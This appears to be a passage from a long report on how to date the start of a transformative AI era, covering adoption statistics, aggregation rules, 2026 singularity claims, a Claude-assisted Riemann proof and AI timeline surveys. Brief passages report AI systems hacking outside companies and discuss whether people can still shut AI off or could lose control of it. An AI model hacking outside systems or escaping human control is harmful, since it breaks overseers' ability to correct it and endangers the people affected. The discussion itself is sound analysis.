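Anthropic's Economic Index measures the amount of AI use, but only for the company's own model, Claude. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and accounts for 21.6% of Claude use, followed by India, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It ranks 21st by the share of people who use any AI, but is far ahead of every other country in the amount of Claude use. The company also compares each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population, so that countries don't rank high merely because they are large. Claude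 is popular with programmers and isn't available in China, so it would be wrong to take its users as typical.

People in poorer countries also use AI for different things. Anthropic found that coding made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with roughly a third worldwide, and that use becomes more varied as adoption rises. Users in low-adoption countries were more likely than those in high-adoption countries to hand over a whole task rather than work through it with the model. Blu Radio reports that, in Microsoft's data on its Copilot assistant, people in the Global South use it more for homework, learning new skills and making content, while people in the North use it more for looking things up, getting advice and shopping.

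It is hard to say which pattern of use brings greater benefits. A student in Bogotá who learns chemistry from a chatbot may gain more than a shopper in Oslo who compares vacuum cleaners. Anthropic warns that the benefits may concentrate in already rich regions, which could reverse the economic convergence of recent decades. That is plausible given the history of other technologies, but the usage data alone can't establish it because they don't measure benefits.

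### AI use by sector

Differences between sectors are at least as large as those between countries, and software is far ahead. Microsoft reports that programmers worldwide uploaded changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, 78% more than a year before. The number of new projects rose by 45%. Contributions associated with AI coding agents rose from 83,000 a month in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28 times as many.

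Uploads measure activity rather than value. But agents' contributions have grown too much for a change in habits to explain, and the growth fits what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own staff. Software is the only sector where it is easy to defend the claim that the transition has begun.

Adoption is slower in physical work. In the first edition of Anthropic's index, from February 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up about 37% of conversations with Claude, and farming, fishing and forestry about 0.1%. Use has since spread further into education, sales and office work, and the figures exclude AI that people don't talk to, such as the software in a robot or a tractor. Even so, a builder who wants AI to lay bricks has to wait for manufacturers to make and deliver the machines, so the delays that held up electrification apply almost unchanged.

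The date a country's transition starts depends partly on what its people do for a living. Suppose AI transforms office work everywhere in 2030 and physical work everywhere in 2045, and a country's transition starts once at least half of its workers are affected. A country with 60% of its workers in offices then starts in 2030, and one with 40% starts in 2045. The dates are 15 years apart even though the technology reached both countries at the same time.

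For some purposes, the sector is a better unit than the country for staging the transition. When it comes to AI, a programmer in Bangalore probably has more in common with one in Seattle than with a farm worker fifty kilometres away. National averages hide such differences, much as provincial averages hid the early fall in births in some Bavarian districts.

### Getting one date from many

People will still want a single date for the world, and there are at least three ways to get one from a list of national dates. It can be the date the first country starts, the date the last one starts, or the population-weighted median, which is the date by which countries with half the world's people have started.

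Rostow's list of take-offs shows how far apart the dates of the first instance, the threshold share and full diffusion can be. Britain's take-off began in 1783. The countries he dated before 1952 held only about a quarter of the world's population in 1950. Adding India and China, which he dated to 1952, brings the share to more than 60%, so the population-weighted median is 1952. The list has no date for the last country to take off.

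| Rule | Rostow's take-offs | Run of Lucas's model (λ = 1%, 150 equal countries) | Half of working-age people using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 1783 | 1800 | By the first half of 2025 |
| Population-weighted median | 1952 | 1869 | Not yet |
| Last country | No date | About 2360, on average | Not yet |

The first-country rule suits anyone who wants to know when something became possible, or who believes that the first country's start makes every other country's inevitable. But it lets a very small country set the date. The Emirates and Singapore, the only two countries above half on Microsoft's figures, contain about 0.2% of the world's people. If they had been provinces of larger neighbours, the first date would have come more than a year later with no change in anyone's behaviour.

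The last-country rule has the faults of full diffusion, and borders make them worse. One closed dictatorship can delay the date indefinitely. The formation of new countries can also affect the date. South Sudan, one of the slowest countries to electrify, became a separate state only in 2011. The date also tends to be later when there are more countries. In the run of Lucas's model, 150 countries take until about 2360 on average, while 15 would take until about 2130.

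The weighted median is much less sensitive to small states and to how borders are drawn, but it gives India and China great influence because together they hold more than a third of humanity. Rostow provisionally dated both to 1952, while many economists would now put the start of fast growth in the late 1970s for China and a little later for India. Using those dates moves the world median by about 25 years. For AI, the median depends heavily on the Chinese figure, which is one of the least certain in Microsoft's data.

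The weighted median also differs from the date when half of all people use AI. Take ten countries of equal size. If 51% of people use AI in six of them and nobody does in the other four, the era has begun under the median country rule, although fewer than a third of people worldwide are users. If 49% use it in all ten, no country has started. Counting people directly is therefore better for studying individuals. Country dates are more useful for decisions that governments make, such as when to change school curricula or unemployment insurance.

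If a singularity were one worldwide event, all three rules would give almost the same year, so the gap between their dates is a rough test of the two positions. For industrialisation, the first country and the weighted median are 169 years apart on Rostow's dates. For a majority using AI, the projections above suggest a gap closer to ten years, which is still much too long for a single event. The gap may be longer for deep use, and longer still for physical work. It could shrink to almost nothing if one laboratory's lead became decisive, but that could not be predicted from the usage figures, which record only how many people have opened a chatbot.

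## Who declares a start, and when they can know

In 2026, several leading figures in the AI industry announced that the Singularity had begun, and the US president proclaimed an "era of Super Intelligence". They had no agreed test, so the reader has to work out which criterion each speaker was using.

### The claims of 2026

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives the dates and wording of the May and July claims. Jack Clark published the text of his October lecture as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), and El Cronista (2026) reported Musk's November post.

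| Date | Speaker | Claim | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | People are "in the foothills of the singularity" | None met yet |
| 22 July | Elon Musk, xAI | "We are in the Singularity" | First instances of unexpected abilities |
| 25 July | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we are now, like, in the singularity" | AI contributes to its own development |
| 17 October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | The singularity has begun | AI works at the frontier of science |
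| 22 November | Elon Musk | Superintelligence has undeniably arrived | First instance of one great mathematical proof |

Hassabis called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. He meant that the Singularity was close but had not started, and the period before it starts could still be long.

In his July post, Musk relied on recent surprises, pointing to AI systems that had hacked outside companies and solved open mathematical problems, according to Live Science. Surprise is a poor test for the start of an era because it depends on what people expected. AlphaGo's victories in 2016 also surprised many experts.

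Altman's writing is more careful than his podcast remark. In a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, he described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code with no human involved. If the larval version is enough, the Singularity began by 2025 at the latest, rather than in July 2026, because engineers were already using AI to help build AI by 2025.

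Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok. He described the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He cited AI's part in proposed solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Researchers have also used AI to design viruses from scratch. Drugs that AI largely designed are now in trials. AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment, which would let them run experiments as well as propose them.

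Clark's definition concerns the pace of science as a whole, so it calls for a trend break, but his examples are first instances. He notes that for half a century the number of researchers has grown rapidly while research productivity has fallen. A reversal of that decline would be the natural test of his claim, but he expects the general speed-up "in the coming years". Someone who accepts his definition could therefore conclude that the singularity is about to begin.

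Clark could reply that the examples are the early part of a process that leads to the rest, which is the same causal argument made for the first-instance criterion. But that is still a forecast, and he doesn't expect full recursive self-improvement until 2027.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Musk called it a feat of superintelligence on 21 November and made the claim in the table on 22 November.

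By then it was more than a claimed proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified it on 21 November. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the checks addressed four questions:

- Does the formal statement match the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it?
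- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem it states?
- Does it depend on a bug in Lean's kernel, the program that checks the steps?

The certificate covers the original hypothesis. Alpöge says that he has also proved a broader version.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The same outlet's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". It also quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who was delighted by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands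 the proof.

The proof therefore seems secure, but it doesn't establish that superintelligence has arrived. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and replaced a step that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations, while Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". Torres notes a report that the collaboration took months and needed repeated expert guidance. The result is strong evidence of what a specialist and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

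### The replies

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met. In comments that Shivam quotes from Business Insider, he pointed out that only a month earlier Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research. This is a good reply to the podcast remark, but it became somewhat less convincing within weeks. By August, on Anthropic's own measure, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research.

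Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." His objection has held up better, because even the doubling of pace that METR later found at Anthropic is not necessarily the self-sustaining loop Good and Vinge had in mind.

Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. Clark's lecture partly answered this almost three months later. Marcus also applied several tests of his own, which The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collects. He noted that the promised age of abundance has not come, and that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. Both points concern AI's economic effects, so they weaken a claim that the era has begun if it rests on a trend-break criterion, but not if it rests on a laboratory result.

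His other test is whether people still control AI. He thinks they can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and don't, mainly because of greed. In July, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI firms asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". If Gao is right, people may have the physical means to switch AI off but lack the institutions to decide to do it. Marcus's argument shows that AI has not escaped human control, but it doesn't show that people can still use that control.

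Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, answered Musk's November post by joking that he had just learned that superintelligence existed, although no car could yet drive itself in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice and that robots can't match an untrained eight-year-old.

This is a strong objection to the word "superintelligence" if it means being better than people at everything. It is a weaker objection to Clark's argument, which requires only an AI that speeds up science, and a machine could do that without being able to drive. However, much of science involves handling physical things, so if robots remain clumsy, AI may transform mathematics years before it transforms chemistry. The comparison with a teenager also raises the question of how much practice an AI needs to learn a skill. A system that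 needs a lot of practice may struggle in fields where data are scarce.

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain from it. Altman and Musk run companies whose value depends on what investors expect of AI. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that Musk and others were "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in the week of the Riemann announcement, about five weeks after Clark's lecture. Alpöge acknowledged that he had discussed the timing with the company's leaders, but said that a cynical reading of it was false. Clark told his readers that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps cause it. The sceptics have interests too. LeCun has founded a company developing an alternative to language models, and Marcus has his bet with Brundage.

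A claim can be true even if the person making it has an interest in it. Musk was praising a competitor's model in November, and the proof passed its checks regardless of who benefited. But checkers could verify the proof because Riemann's statement was fixed in advance, whereas nobody had specified what would count as the start of the singularity.

### Executive Order 14434

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had first asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" received 65% of more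 than 50,000 votes.

The order does contain a criterion of sorts. Its full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the new name by saying that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the field got its old one. The old name comes from a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and it listed self-improvement among its research topics. By that standard, AI has only begun to do what was envisioned in 1955.

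The legal definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a date. For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals people have set. An email spam filter qualifies, as does Deep Blue, the chess computer from 1997. Read literally, the order declares the start of an era in 2026, though the technology that defines that era is decades old.

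The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition that reflects the capabilities it describes. No draft appears to be public, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be published. Kratsios may have delivered it privately or be late.

Only Congress can change the definition in the statute, and the order places no obligations on private companies. Trump has still pushed for wider use of the new name. In October he posted that the White House regards anyone who says "artificial intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". In late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' statements to investors, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026)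 notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking process and opponents could challenge it as compelled speech.

None of this affects when the era began, because renaming a technology doesn't change what it can do. A new statutory definition could matter more. If Congress attached legal duties to systems above a stated level of ability, courts might have to decide when the first system reached that level. They would need a more precise definition than the order's phrase about "limitless opportunities".

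### OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI could have gained billions of dollars by declaring AGI. Its early agreements with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to its technology but excluded AGI, and left OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. This definition is measurable, but profits depend as much on prices and competition as on intelligence, so a brilliant system that OpenAI gave away would not qualify.

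In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would have access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration, which explains why they wanted an independent panel. The companies did not say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what definition of AGI it would apply.

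The companies amended the deal again in April 2026, and much less now depends on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI will pay Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, and a finding of AGI would no longer end the payments. Brockman's remark in September about having reached AGI was a personal opinion and did not invoke the contract. Both companies had good legal advice and a great deal of money at stake, and they chose calendar dates over a date that depended on recognising AGI.

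### How economists date recessions

American economists have a better-tested procedure for declaring a start. A committee of academics at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit organisation, decides when recessions in the United States start and end. It looks for a decline in economic activity that is significant (depth), spreads across the economy (diffusion) and lasts more than a few months (duration). The decline has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weaker result on another.

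The committee waits until it is confident, which can take a long time. It announced on 1 December 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. In between, the bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed and Congress had approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system. The committee took only four months to date the next peak, announcing on 8 June 2020 that it had come in February. Employment had fallen so far, in so many industries, that the committee was willing to call the downturn a recession even if it proved brief, and it ended after two months.

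The difference between these delays fits the earlier calculation about breaks in growth. A committee could probably say within a year that AI had raised American growth by 20 percentage points, but it might need decades to say that AI had raised growth by one point.

### Starts that show only afterwards

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that some statements about beginnings are impossible to know at the time, however good the evidence. His example was "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". He imagined a chronicler who knows about every event the moment it happens and writes it down. In May 1618, he could record that Protestant nobles had thrown two of the emperor's governors out of a window in Prague, and soon afterwards that a war had begun. But he could not record that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description depends on when the war ended, in 1648.

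"The transformative AI era began in 2026" is a statement of this kind if the era requires a lasting change, because even a perfect record of 2026 would not cover the years after it. Danto's argument does not apply to statements that refer only to the present and the past, such as "an AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026" or "more than half of working-age people in Singapore used AI this year." A committee could confirm either of these within weeks, but it could not yet confirm that the event started an era.

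Danto's argument is also weaker where a good theory predicts what comes next. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi announced within minutes that the first nuclear reactor had become self-sustaining, because physicists knew that was what an exponential rise in neutrons without levelling off meant. They didn't have to wait to see what nuclear power would do to the world. A comparable theory of AI research would let someone announce a self-sustaining acceleration soon after it began, but the existing calculations are too sensitive to their inputs to support such an announcement.

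Nick Bostrom gives a different reason for doubt by comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which nothing can return. A traveller who falls into a large enough black hole feels nothing special while crossing the horizon, and The Week quotes Bostrom as saying that "everything still seems the same as before". Physicists define the horizon by whether light will ever escape from a place, so its position depends partly on what falls in later. The traveller therefore also faces part of the problem Danto described.

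Bostrom's comparison fits a point of no return, such as the loss of human control over AI, better than it fits the other criteria. People inside a growing economy can measure its growth, and surveys can measure AI use as well after a threshold as before it. Clark called his lecture "Inside the Event Horizon" and claimed convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. If Bostrom's comparison were exact, Clark could not have had such evidence. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from experience and so resemble a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

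The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks dramatic from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every year, then at any date half of its current level was added in the past year and nine-tenths in the past 3.3 years. Observers in 2016 and 2026 would both see a mostly flat past and a steep future, and each might conclude that they were living at the turning point.

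Seth is right that steepness is not evidence of a turning point, which undermines arguments, such as Musk's, that infer one from a run of astonishing results. But a change in the growth rate does look different to people living through it. If the doubling time fell from a year to six months, nine-tenths of the present level would eventually have arrived in the past 1.7 years rather than the past 3.3. METR compared growth rates, so Seth's objection doesn't apply to its finding, although the finding has other weaknesses.

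### A committee for AI

A committee like the one that dates recessions could remove some of the confusion. It could publish its indicators, survey questions and populations in advance, so that nobody could move the date by changing a definition later. It could exclude anyone who owns shares in AI companies. Its members could examine confidential evidence, as METR did at Anthropic, and might learn of an important system before the public did. They could wait for later evidence before backdating a start, as demographers do with declines in fertility.

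The committee would probably not have declared a start in 2026 if it required depth, diffusion and duration together. The change in software and mathematics is deep, but it has not spread far into the rest of the economy, and the measured speed-up at Anthropic goes back only to October 2025. The 2020 recession suggests that the members would not have to wait long if the change became large enough.

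But a committee could not discover which criterion is correct. The recession committee can date recessions because economists already agree roughly on what a recession is and have more than 30 American examples since 1854 to compare. Transformative AI has only two usual precedents, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and historians still dispute their dates. Experts could vote instead, and one forecasting panel does count AGI as existing if most of its members agree that it does. A vote would give a definite date, but it would be the date when expert opinion changed. Geologists voted against making the Anthropocene a formal epoch, but their vote did not settle when people began to dominate the planet.

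A committee also could not give much warning. In 2008, Congress acted because banks were failing, without waiting for economists to date the recession. A government worried about AI could likewise tie its safeguards to specific measurements, such as whether a laboratory's AI has passed the laboratory's own threshold for self-improvement, and leave the start of the era to be dated later.

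## How far the choice of criterion moves the date

An invented transition can show how much the criterion matters by itself, because everyone can agree on all the facts.

A laboratory builds the first system in year 0. The world's countries fall into three groups, which hold 20%, 50% and 30% of its people. In each group, the share of people using the technology follows a logistic curve with a growth rate (k) of 0.3. The share reaches half in year 20 in the first group, year 30 in the second and year 45 in the third. World economic growth rises in proportion to use, after a ten-year delay while firms reorganise, and ends up 2 percentage points higher than before.

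To find the world's share in a given year, we multiply each group's share by its part of the population and add the results. In year 31, 96% of people in the first group use the technology, 57% in the second and 1.5% in the third:

0.2 × 96% + 0.5 × 57% + 0.3 × 1.5% ≈ 48%

The world passes half about five months later. The other dates come from the same sum.

| Criterion | Year |
|---|---|
| The first system exists | 0 |
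| 1% of the world's people use it | 10 |
| 10% of the world's people use it | 19 |
| Half the people in the first group of countries use it | 20 |
| Half the world's people use it | 31 |
| World growth is 1 point higher | 41 |
| Half the people in the last group of countries use it | 45 |
| 90% of the world's people use it | 47 |
| 99% of the world's people use it | 56 |

The choice of criterion moves the date by up to 56 years, but some criteria that sound very different give nearly the same date. A threshold of a tenth of humanity puts the start at year 19, and a threshold of a majority in the richest countries puts it at year 20.

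Statisticians could confirm the rise in growth only some time after the growth date. If growth varies from year to year as much as it does in the United States, they would have only an even chance of confirming the rise by about year 50. The table has no row for a self-sustaining speed-up of research because the adoption curves don't determine when it happens, which could be in year 1 or never.

The curves are unreliable at their low end. The formula gives 0.06% in year 0, which would be nearly five million users at today's world population, even though only one system exists then.

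### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 19 | 31 | 47 | 56 |
| Twice as fast within each group (k = 0.6), same midpoints | 15 | 20 | 31 | 46 | 51 |
| Midpoints half as far apart (years 20, 25 and 32.5) | 9 | 17 | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| The whole timetable three times as fast | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 19 |

Faster adoption within each group shortens the gaps at both ends of the curve. The climb from 90% to 99%, for example, takes about four years instead of nine. But the gap between 10% and 90% falls only from 29 years to 26, because most of it is time spent waiting for the last group. The 1% date moves later, since a steeper curve with the same midpoint starts later.

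Bringing the groups closer together has a much larger effect on the middle of the range, where the gap between 10% and 90% falls to 19 years. Every gap shrinks by the same proportion only if the whole timetable speeds up, including the wait between the first system and its first users.

Incomplete adoption mainly affects the late dates. If use in the last group levelled off at 60%, the world total would stop at 88% and never reach the 90% or 99% threshold. The date when it reaches 50% would move by less than a month.

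For AI, projections from Microsoft's data show the Global South reaching a majority about 12 years after the first countries. That is roughly half the 25 years between the first and last groups here, so the third row of the table is probably a better guide than the first. But those data don't measure depth of use, and the countries may be further apart on that.

The example also assumes that every criterion refers to the same technology. In arguments about AI, people often apply the first-instance criterion to AGI and the threshold criterion to chatbots, which can reverse the order of the dates. More than a tenth of humanity already uses ChatGPT every week, while Gary Marcus and many others think no AGI exists yet. For them, the 10% date has passed and the first instance is still to come.

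### Tasks and occupations

Real forecasts show similar gaps, even when the questions seem to be about the same event. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. Each round has included two questions about machines that outperform people at everything.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the wording used in the third round, from 2023. One question was about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other applied the same test to every occupation. Both included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

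| Survey year | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported a wait of 122 years. The 2024 figures, which were not published until September 2026, come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

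Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. On that reading, the second date should be no later than the first. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap, but they suggested several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about occupations, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to go.
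- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have ignored the instruction and dated the adoption of the machines.

The second explanation is plausible, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date. The last explanation would mean that some respondents used something like the full-diffusion criterion without being asked to. They would have pictured hospitals without surgeons, when the question was about machines that could perform surgery. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the published answers. A later round could test them by leaving the examples out of half the questionnaires and asking about adoption directly in another version.

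The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

Choices other than the criterion also move the survey dates. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a set probability, and the other half gave the probability of reaching it by set years. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave an even chance in 17 years and the second in 34. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts also make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. A ten-year difference between two such forecasts may therefore come entirely from the question format or the analysis rather than the criterion.

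The answers may also be a poor guide to what people building the most advanced systems expect. According to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

### The last tenth of tasks

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI" in their questions. In 2018, they asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. All the answers concern feasibility, not adoption.

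| Share of tasks | Median wait, many specialised systems together | Median wait, one broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years | 32.5 years |
| 99% | 50 years | 50 years |

For specialised systems, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubles the wait. If progress followed a logistic curve through the first two answers, that last step would take about 16 years, but respondents expected it to take 25. They seem to have thought the remaining tasks would be unusually hard. For a single broad system, the same step lengthens the wait by only about half.

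The doubling also depends on using the median. The mean wait for specialised systems rises from 65 years to 78, because a few people gave extremely late dates. Another 15 of the 164 people who finished the survey gave answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues read as "never" for the 99% scenarios, so a criterion that requires nearly all tasks yields no date for some forecasters.

By these respondents' estimates, AI had already passed a low threshold by 2018. Their median answer was that it could do 21.5% of paid tasks that year, just above the 20% Davidson uses as his starting point. Davidson's test is stricter, though, so two people who both set the threshold at 20% of tasks could disagree about whether AI has already reached it.

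### First instances of AGI

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has two questions about the first AGI. The one about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass four tests:

- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award based on the Turing test
- resolve ambiguous pronouns with at least 90% accuracy
- score as well as the top quarter of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam
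- learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

The question about the "first general" system requires an AI to convince judges that it is human during two hours of hostile questioning, which can include pictures and sound. The AI must also assemble a complicated model car when connected to suitable robotic equipment, and do very well on tests of general knowledge and programming.

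In late July 2026, Metaculus's question list showed medians of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one. Both questions use a first-instance criterion, yet their dates are about four years apart, perhaps mostly because of the car requirement. The dates also depend on when someone runs the tests. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019, so a system could be good enough for some time before anyone set up an equivalent contest. Both medians predate GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, so they may well have changed since.

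The Forecasting Research Institute instead relies on the agreement of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. It counts AGI as existing once most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May 2026, gives a median 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does happen by then, the median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047.

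The expert date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century, which has an 80% chance of happening. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it will agree by 2050, so the overall chance of agreement by then is only 40%. The year by which the overall chance reaches 50% must be later.

Forecasts of what a panel will say are also easy to misread as probabilities of the outcome itself. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its report after a critic noticed that it had made this mistake. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. That doesn't mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, since experts who were all certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would put the chance of a majority choosing it at zero.

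The AI Futures Project uses a series of first instances inside AI companies. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, placed a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI better than the best human researchers at AI research by September, and superintelligence by the end of the year. The group later pushed its forecasts back, but its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, now thinks "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks from AI think those risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

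These milestones describe very different abilities, but they all fall within one year because each system is supposed to help build the next. The choice between them barely moves the date if progress is that fast, but if it is slower, the superhuman coder could exist for years before the superhuman researcher, and people would have to decide which one starts the era.

### Separating criteria from forecasters

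| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI does AI research better than the best people | 2027, unless laboratories deliberately slow down |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "weakly general" tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the "first general" tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, survey of 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
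| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, survey of 2018 | AI can do 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| AI Impacts, survey of 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

The criteria explain only part of this 71-year range. Building machines that outperform people at every task, including physical ones, is harder than meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, but the date for it in the table is eight years earlier. Different people made the two forecasts, and the panel also needs time to recognise an AGI.

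An Anthropic survey allows a cleaner comparison because it put the same questions to the US public and Anthropic's own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected the first and more than half expected the second.

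The American figure is 34 points lower when the question is about a large share of one's own work rather than a first instance. The figure for Anthropic's staff on the question about discoveries is 52 points higher than the American one. This suggests that beliefs about the pace of AI matter at least as much as the criterion. Anthropic's staff know more than most people about what its models can do, but the company benefits if others share their expectations.

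The choice of criterion also affects how many researchers think the threshold has already been passed. A Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, found that 22% thought AGI already existed and 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, but only 6% thought superintelligence existed. The poll is too small to rank the first two, but the gap between them and superintelligence is probably real.

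None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for adoption or faster growth. If the Metaculus date of October 2032 is right and the technology then follows the original invented timetable, half the world will be using it in 2064. If it spreads three times as fast, that will happen in 2043, about 21 years earlier, even though the first instance has the same date in both cases.

### Matching criteria to purposes

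An obvious response is to choose a criterion for each purpose instead of looking for a single date. Safety measures need an early date, labour policy needs a threshold based on work or income, and economic historians can wait for a break in the growth trend.

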